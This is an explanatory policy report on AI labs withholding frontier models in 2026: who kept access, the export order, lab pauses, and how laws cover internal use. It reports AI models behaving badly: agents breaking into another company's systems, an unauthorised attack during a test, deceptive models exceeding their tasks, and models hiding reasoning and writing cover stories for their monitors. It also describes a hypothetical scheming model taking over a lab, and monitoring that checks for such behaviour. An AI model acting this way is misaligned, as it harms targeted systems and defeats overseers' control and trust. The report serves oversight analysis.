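The ability to find unknown software flaws is most valuable to an attacker who has it alone. If only one organisation can run a model with this ability, it can use a flaw to break into other people's systems before the software's maker knows about it. Once the maker has a comparable model, it can search its own code and fix what it finds. Defenders also benefit from a head start, which was the point of Project Glasswing. But an intelligence agency with the same few months of access could collect flaws and, even after losing the model, keep using them until somebody fixed them.

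A company that finds a promising drug or a better chip design with a withheld model also keeps the result if a pause later forces it to switch the model off. By the time a competitor gets a similar model, the first company may have a patent. Research methods can be just as valuable, and Anthropic evidently believes that competitors could use what it has learned. It redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its assessment, and told METR that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

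For a government, part of the advantage comes from other people not knowing what the model can do. Stix and colleagues cite a comparison with wartime codebreakers, who gave their side a decisive edge because so few people knew what they could do. METR gave the example of a model that can make photorealistic pictures of anything. Whoever has the model can deceive people more easily if they don't know to be suspicious of pictures. A government could use a secret capability like this against a foreign enemy or its own voters. It would find it harder to use a withheld model to build a better one, unless it also controlled a lab's researchers and chips.

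Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios in which internal use goes badly wrong. In one, a lab unknowingly assigns AI research to a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model gains access to more and more of the lab's resources and influences how the lab builds its successors. The lab loses control while believing it is gaining an advantage. In the other, one company's rapid internal progress gives it, unnoticed by outsiders, enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the second would require much more capable models than anyone has publicly shown. But a pause that left internal use unrestricted would do little to prevent either.

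### Will labs stop releasing their best models?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. His first argument in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) is that as progress speeds up, the same delay in months makes a larger difference in capability. If time horizons doubled every 1.8 months, for instance, a four-month delay would make internal models' time horizons about 4.7 times as long as those of public models, instead of 2.2 times.

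Patel suspects that the delay before release will also grow. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, secure its arrangements with cloud partners, and train the model for jobs such as making slides, which do nothing for AI research. All this takes effort away from building the next model. Releases may also become unpopular as models begin to replace white-collar workers, and a lab could avoid the anger by keeping its models internal. He also argues that a lab that expects to reach superintelligence first will care less about selling a little more of what it has now. He proposes requiring labs to release a model before using it to build the next.

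Labs also kept models internal before 2026. Stix and colleagues list several cases, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it, and Voice Engine, a speech model available inside OpenAI for more than a year. The fifteen weeks for a Mythos-class model is shorter than both, so the delay has not clearly grown. But these comparisons understate the problem because they include only models that labs eventually released, not the stronger ones that Mills's sources describe.

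Revenue is the main reason to doubt Patel's forecast. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This money pays for computing power, so a lab that stopped selling models would soon have trouble paying for research. But a lab can satisfy customers with a model that is at least as good for the price as what competitors offer, while keeping a much stronger one for itself.

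Feedback is a weaker reason to release a model. Stix and colleagues note that public models typically get more rounds of testing and feedback from a wider range of users, while a lab may discover an internal model's faults only when something goes wrong. Withholding models therefore leaves a lab knowing less about how they fail, which is bad for safety. The lab may lose little that it needs for AI research, because its own researchers can tell it whether a model is good at research.

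So competition is the main reason public models stay close to internal ones, and a pause could weaken it. If an agreement stopped every lab from releasing stronger models, each could keep selling its current product without fear of losing customers to a better one, and Patel's forecast would be much more likely to come true. An agreement that capped only training would leave labs competing for customers. With no stronger successor on the way, a lab would have to weigh the income from selling its best existing model against the value of being the only one to use it.

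## Who kept access when frontier models were withheld in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld frontier models in 2026, and in June the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models off the market. In most of these cases the developer's staff could still use the withheld model, and sometimes chosen companies and government agencies could too. There were two partial exceptions. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the new models, and in July OpenAI stopped some of its researchers' work with frontier models after its agents broke into another company's systems.

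### Mythos before the public release

Amodei later listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was the fifteen-week wait before the public got a Mythos-class model. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his estimate that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

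Anthropic gave up sales, but it may not have lost much of its research lead, because its own staff had the model throughout. They came to use it broadly, often giving it more permissions and less human supervision than earlier models.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using Claude Mythos for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project in April. They could scan their own and open-source software for flaws, and attack their own systems to test the defences. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that it invited about 150 more organisations in early June.

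Google builds frontier models, so limiting Mythos Preview to cybersecurity also kept a competitor from using it for AI research, at least as long as Google obeyed the terms. Customers faced a similar restriction after the public release. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was using safeguards to make Fable 5's answers less useful, without telling customers, when they used it to develop frontier models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and later decided to make the restriction visible. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers were giving Claude a growing share of their work. The June release therefore gave the public a product, but not the same help with AI research that Anthropic's staff had.

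Responsibility for cyber defence did not guarantee a US agency access to Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, was using the model in April, according to two sources in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Two days after the NSA report, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to secure banks and power plants, did not have the model. The NSA's British counterparts had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

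At the time it was unclear what the NSA did with Mythos Preview. In June a US official described the work as red-teaming, in which authorised staff attack their own networks to find weaknesses. This account is third-hand, since the official told The Economist's defence editor, who posted about it on X, and Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported the post. Red-teaming is defensive, but an agency that uses a model for it also learns how well the model might work against other networks.

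Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could check how people used Mythos Preview. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have demanded the model's release or prevented it. The European Union could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August, and California's law requires disclosure but does not let the state halt a release. Anthropic reported in April that outside testers, including some from governments, had examined the model for dangerous abilities, but such tests reveal little about what staff and partners do with a model afterwards. Anthropic's own control over access was also imperfect, since a group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos within weeks of the announcement.

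### The export order of June 12

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, although the order did not require this. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available.

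The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models Anthropic tested could find the same flaws. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic could have responded badly even if the problem was minor.

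Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence for a particular export when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain it.

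Both grounds were open to doubt. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that remote use of software was not an export. It had also never used a country-specific rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. In a letter to Lutnick, four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the public notice process in the 2018 Act and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

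The order shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of both models for two weeks. On June 26 a letter from Lutnick let them use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's American employees kept using the models. The order did not forbid it, and Anthropic wrote only that it had suspended access "for all users". But during the suspension, the company trained a new filter against the Amazon technique, and researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Some people at Anthropic and in the government probably had to run Fable 5 to do this work.

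Some NSA analysts learned that they could no longer use Mythos 5, according to one of Defense One's sources. Another source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. Lutnick had aimed the order at foreigners, so the analysts' loss of access seems to have been a side effect.

Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos still had Mythos Preview during the suspension, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join Glasswing before the order but then learned that it would not get the model, and it had no obvious way to appeal. Anthropic's public statement about the order named only the two newer models. The company did not explain how it decided which defenders could use Mythos Preview, one of the world's best hacking tools.

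The government then restored access in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the public got Fable 5 back on July 1. The approved organisations could therefore use a model of this class up to five days before almost everyone else.

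Many of those waiting were defenders too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives had asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Their complaint is fair against any restriction that exempts a short list of organisations, because hospitals and small software makers that aren't on the list also have to fix flaws in their software.

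After the dispute, the government had better access to future models than the public will have. As the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The stated purpose is to evaluate the models and test their safeguards before broad release. Anthropic also promised to provide staff to help the evaluators and significant computing power.

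### GPT-5.6 and the confidential White House process

On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers. The US government had requested this limit, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best models.

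OpenAI had shown the government what GPT-5.6 could do and told it which customers would get access. Those customers could use the model before their competitors. OpenAI called the limit on access a "short-term step" towards wider release in the coming weeks. The request concerned release, so OpenAI's own staff could keep using the model and still comply.

An executive order of June 2 set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models, and set an August deadline for agencies to create a formal process for assessing the models' cyber abilities. On August 7, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that a new process involving the White House and AI companies could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. Many details of the process remained confidential.

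The secrecy matters for private use because early access for testing can easily become access for operations. Officials who want to know whether a model can break into a network have to let it try, which requires much the same access as using it for a real break-in. A public rule could specify which agencies may receive an unreleased model, what they may do with it and when they have to give it up. Nobody outside the process can tell whether its confidential terms include such a rule. The promises Anthropic published in June describe evaluation as the purpose but do not forbid other uses.

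The government could publish the list of permitted purposes without revealing anything about a particular flaw or model. There are good reasons to keep some other details confidential, since a detailed description of how a model breaks into a power grid would help attackers, and companies have trade secrets to protect.

### OpenAI halts part of its own research

In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI restricted its own researchers. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several measures, starting with limits on inference. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters, the groups of computers its researchers use, for any work in which a model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute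 code fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller training runs went ahead. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy. A model at that level could attack well-defended systems without being told how, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Many jobs involving Astra then stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

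OpenAI's staff kept some access to Astra. The company required monitoring whenever the model used tools, even when the use was not for training or testing. Automated detectors look for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine what the model did. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the inference it covers.

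This is the most detailed published account of a lab restricting its own use of a withheld model, and it shows that a lab can do this without switching the model off. But the monitors check for misbehaviour by the model, such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. A researcher who used Astra to design its successor would not trigger an alert unless the model misbehaved. Enforcing a ban on AI research would require different rules, and OpenAI's own staff would still receive the alerts.

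OpenAI said in August that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). By October a model called GPT-6 Astra was public, and Epoch AI was using it in tests. The halt delayed OpenAI's research as well as its sales, unlike Anthropic's decision in the spring to withhold Mythos Preview from customers.

About two weeks after OpenAI's account appeared, Anthropic announced that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents, including an unauthorised attack by Mythos 5 during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compared the two companies' responses and described no ban on internal use of finished models at Anthropic. The company built a system that scans a model's actions as it works and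 blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after the Hugging Face breach, and both companies arranged for METR to review what had happened. These reviews covered the incidents, not whether the halts were real. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the slowdowns but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

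In September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. There is no public evidence on whether staff kept using the shelved model. OpenAI may have had little use for it, because a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is a poor research assistant.

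### The unreleased models of November

By late November, the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI had moved from delaying models to never releasing them. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, who said many employees no longer believed that anyone could safely release the strongest internal models. The models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

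The staff disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem, and some who doubted they could wanted the companies to stop training new models. If the companies instead kept future frontier models for internal use, they could still release products for business, science and mathematics. They would have access to their models' full abilities and decide which ones to sell.

The employees' reasons for withholding the models do not support using them freely inside the company. Internal use would be a sensible compromise if the only worry were that criminals might buy access, but a model that deceives its monitors can do so in a research cluster as well as in a customer's office, and unreleased models caused the Hugging Face breach. This supports the Anthropic spokesperson's reply that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The spokesperson also told Mills that the company's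 responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release". OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Their concern was premature release, which is almost the opposite of the worry that companies will hoard their best models. Both worries are reasonable, because a company may sell a model too early under pressure to earn money, or withhold it from sale but let its own staff use it with too little care.

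The investigation relies mostly on anonymous sources and gives no figure for how many employees can use the models or how much of their work goes into building successors. Mills did not report that either company had adopted a permanent policy of internal use only. The best-documented uses are in mathematics. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at Anthropic, an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of problems.

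### Documented use and inference

The table lists what is publicly known about each case. "Not reported" means that the answer is unclear from accounts of the event.

| Case | What stopped | Who kept access, and for what | How long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | General release | Anthropic's staff, for broad internal work; Glasswing partners, for cybersecurity; the NSA, reportedly for red-teaming | February 24 to June 9 | Outside testers before release; no regulator with power over the decision |
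| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access for foreigners by order, and for all customers in practice | Some companies, to older Mythos Preview; approved US organisations, to Mythos 5 from June 26; Anthropic's American staff: not reported | June 12 to July 1 | The Commerce Department |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | General release | Approved customers; purposes not reported | From June 26, for a planned period of weeks | The government, which knew the customers' names |
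| OpenAI's halt | Some training and some internal inference | OpenAI's staff, to Astra under monitoring | Two weeks for some training, longer for other work | OpenAI's own teams; METR and Redwood Research for the breach |
| Anthropic's halt | Some training of unreleased models | Not reported | Several weeks | METR, for the incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release | Not reported | A later version came out in November | Not reported |
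| Unreleased models in November | General release | Company researchers, for mathematics and other research | Continuing in late November | Not reported |

The evidence that people used withheld models is strong for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic published the date its staff began using it and named many of its partners. The evidence about what people used withheld models for is much weaker. The NSA had a model that could break into computer systems and a mission that includes doing so abroad, which makes offensive use plausible but doesn't establish it. Anthropic's measurements make it very likely that withheld models helped build their successors, but nobody has published how much of that help came from models that customers could not use at the time.

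The claim that the companies withheld models to get ahead is also an inference, and a weak one. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, and its August measures caused what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that mainly wanted a private advantage would be unlikely to stop its own researchers. Anthropic had commercial reasons to sell Mythos sooner. But even a company that withholds a model for safety gains any private advantage its staff can get from using it.

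All of these events were release delays or partial halts, not general moratoriums. Every competitor could keep training while Anthropic held back Mythos. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview about eight months earlier. If a general ban on training stronger models had started in February, GLM-5.3's developer could not have caught up lawfully, and the people with access to Mythos could have kept their advantage while the ban lasted.

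## Do existing laws cover internal and government use?

Existing laws cover some internal use and very little government use. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The EU's AI Act may also apply to internal use, though how far is unsettled. These laws mostly require developers to submit written documents to officials. None of the three would have let a regulator switch off Mythos Preview while Anthropic's staff were using it in March.

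### What triggers a duty in California and New York

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), legal duties can begin when a company trains a model, uses it internally, gives someone else access, or has an accident with it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York's RAISE Act is very similar, and the two laws require identical safety frameworks and public reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

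The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. This definition applies even if the developer never releases the model. A frontier developer is "large", and has many more duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

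| Event | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer trains a frontier model | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework and file a disclosure statement with the state |
| A large developer uses a frontier model internally | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
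| A developer gives a third party access | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report |
| A critical safety incident occurs | Report it within 15 days | Report it within 72 hours |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, evade its developer's control, or help someone make a biological weapon. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model, so it includes harm from a model the company never releases.

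The public will not see the summaries about internal use. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made risk assessments of internal models public, but an amendment replaced this with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The public does get transparency reports, but a developer must publish one only when it gives a third party access to a model. A pause that banned release would therefore stop these reports on new models while developers kept using the models internally, so outsiders might know less about the strongest models during the pause than before it.

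Sharing a model with a few partners counts as giving third parties access, unless the sharing is primarily for developing or evaluating the model. The Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic published its safety report. The law may have required an earlier report, depending on what the partners mainly used the model for in those weeks.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If someone steals a withheld model's weights, the theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no injuries or catastrophic damage were reported. That incident would therefore probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and thereby materially increased catastrophic risk. The models that reportedly wrote cover stories for their monitors come closer to meeting this test, but the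 test excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

### A developer that never releases anything

Google would have to follow both state laws for a model it never released, because it earns far more than $500 million from other products. A laboratory funded by investors that sold nothing would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and it could not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not have to publish a safety framework or send summaries about internal use to the state. In New York, the attorney general could not seek the main civil penalties against it, because they apply only to large developers under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

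California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A secretive lab with enough chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is not one of those companies, and it is the sort of developer a government would want to hear from during a pause. A test based on computing power or spending would cover such a lab.

New York's law also applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A company that sells a model nationwide can hardly avoid New York, but it could easily keep a withheld model out of the state by running it elsewhere and giving its New York staff no access. California is harder to avoid because several of the leading labs are based there.

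### Does the EU AI Act apply to internal models?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a coding agent, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The strictest model rules cover those with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 55, their providers must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. But a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the EU market, so a developer that never does so can argue that it has no such duties.

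Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act can apply to AI a company uses only internally. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include a company's "own use". A lab usually has to connect its model to tools, code and data to make it useful, which makes the model part of a system. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. By this reasoning, if a lab's employees in Dublin use a coding agent built on its withheld model, the lab has duties for both the model and the agent.

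Apollo describes three other ways to reach the same result. Making a system available for business use in the EU, including in the developer's own business, might count as placing it on the market. Article 2(1)(b) covers users of AI systems in the EU, which could include a foreign developer's European staff. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign developers when people use a system's output in the EU. A lab that ran a withheld model only in California could therefore still fall under the Act if its European staff used the results.

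Two research exemptions limit this argument. One of them, Article 2(8), exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo reads this as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview before February 24 would be exempt, but any use by European staff after that date would not.

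Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, a phrase the Act does not define. Apollo borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to controlled, laboratory-scale work that does not aim at a product. Using a model to build the next commercial model would not qualify under that definition. The European Commission could choose a broader one, though, that allows projects on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider. A lab would also have a better claim that its research was not aimed at a product if it planned never to sell the successor either. But it would have to use the model only for research, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for all kinds of work.

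Apollo admits that the question is open. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting systems into service, but for models it mentions only placing them on the market, and a company could argue that lawmakers intended the difference. Recital 97 also helps Apollo less than it first appears to, because it exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital's next sentence supports Apollo's position, since under it models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital only guides interpretation and cannot create a duty by itself.

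Apollo's reading seems better for frontier models, because the risks in Article 55 do not depend on whether a company has customers. A company with good lawyers could still contest that reading for years.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the Act. According to Kwon and Casper, Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life and to prepare a safety framework before selling it. Commitment 9 requires them to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But Commitment 7 requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place the model on the market. For a withheld model, the regulator gets a general description of the company's procedures and reports of serious incidents. Measure 4.1 also lets each company decide how much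 risk is acceptable.

### Three gaps, and what has changed since January

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the two state laws and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill then before the US Senate. They found three gaps in how these rules cover internal use.

In California and New York, a developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. One gap is that neither law defines "extensively." A small team that runs a model around the clock on thousands of chips may use it far more than a thousand employees who each ask it a few questions, but a company that counted only users could conclude the opposite. New York can probably fix this by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended RAISE Act,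 which the governor signed in March, gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority.

Another gap is that regulators assess models at fixed moments while companies keep changing them. In Kwon and Casper's example, a system passes an assessment in January, and the company then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it need not tell anyone until the next quarterly summary. Later laws have not solved this. If METR's time-horizon trend holds, a model could complete tasks almost twice as long by the time the next summary is due.

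The last gap is that regulators don't know which models companies have. Under the Senate bill, the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but it would first have to know which developer to ask. Kwon and Casper note that a company could run a powerful internal model for years without the department finding out. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to identify themselves in a disclosure statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its models.

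Kwon and Casper also objected that neither state had an independent way to check what companies report. Illinois later enacted SB 315, in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits will reveal more about private use if auditors can see what staff do with a model, and not only the company's safety procedures. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access like an employee's, could see more, but neither California nor New York requires one.

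Until then, regulators depend heavily on employees willing to speak up. California protects those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A researcher who used a withheld model to design its successor might not qualify either. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

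### Who could order a developer to stop?

New York comes closest to requiring permission for internal use. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and running a model internally is a way of operating it. But the developer can meet this condition by filing the statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law, without having to show that the model is safe.

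California and New York rely mainly on fines. The maximum is $1 million per violation, except that New York allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first. At the highest rate reported at OpenAI, $23,000 a day, a single researcher would use $1 million worth of coding agents in about six weeks. A company would not give up its best model to avoid a fine that small, though it might to avoid the bad publicity.

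A developer can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework. If a developer promised in its framework to stop using a model after certain test results but kept using it, New York's attorney general could seek a penalty. But the developer writes the framework, so it largely decides which promises the state can enforce. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law imposes a waiting period before a developer uses a new model for AI research.

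The European Commission has had stronger powers under Article 93 of the AI Act since August. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal and recall are remedies for products on a market and do little about a model that only the developer's staff can use. An order to reduce the risk could require changes to internal use, but only if the Act applies to the model.

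The US has no general federal law covering internal and government use of frontier AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on very large training runs, whether or not they planned to release the model. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The voluntary process he set up in June 2026 does not require developers to show the government models they intend to withhold.

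The government used export law to restrict internal use this year. Its June order against Anthropic was unusually forceful, but it restricted only foreigners, so a lab with mostly American staff could have continued its research. A government that wanted to restrict internal use during a pause would need a new law or a very broad reading of an existing one.

### When the user is a government

The state laws largely exclude the federal government. Both laws leave risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" out of their definition of catastrophic risk. If an intelligence agency lawfully used a withheld model to attack a foreign power grid, the developer would not have to include that risk in its assessments. New York also defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a military laboratory that trained its own frontier model would not count as a frontier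 developer under its law.

A company that supplies the government is still covered. If it gave a withheld model only to the Pentagon for operations, it would be making the model available to a third party and would have to publish a transparency report, though it could redact details to protect national security. If the Pentagon received the model mainly for evaluation, the company would not have to publish a report. The company's legal duty therefore depends on the vague line between testing a model and using it, which is already a problem in the confidential White House process.

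Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that a company or government places on the market, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a system that serves both a defence ministry and commercial customers remains under the Act, but a separate version for the ministry alone would not. Member states also keep their own powers over national security. During a pause, a European government could therefore use a dedicated military system without breaking the Act, even if a similar civilian system had to meet strict conditions.

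### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

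1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and prevent them from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

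The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, but they didn't promise to support any particular bill.

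The long extracts from the accord in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) mention neither internal use nor government customers. The controls during training would apply to a model that a company never released. After training, coverage depends on whether "deployment" includes use by the company's own staff, the same ambiguity that Kwon and Casper found in legislation. Even if it does, the auditors would check whether a model was behaving as intended. A company whose withheld model passed that check could still use it to build a successor or lend it to a spy agency.

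Trump signed the accord alongside the executives, but all four layers apply to the companies. The government made no commitment about which models its own agencies may use or what they may do with them.

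## How did nuclear and biological agreements treat states that kept the capability?

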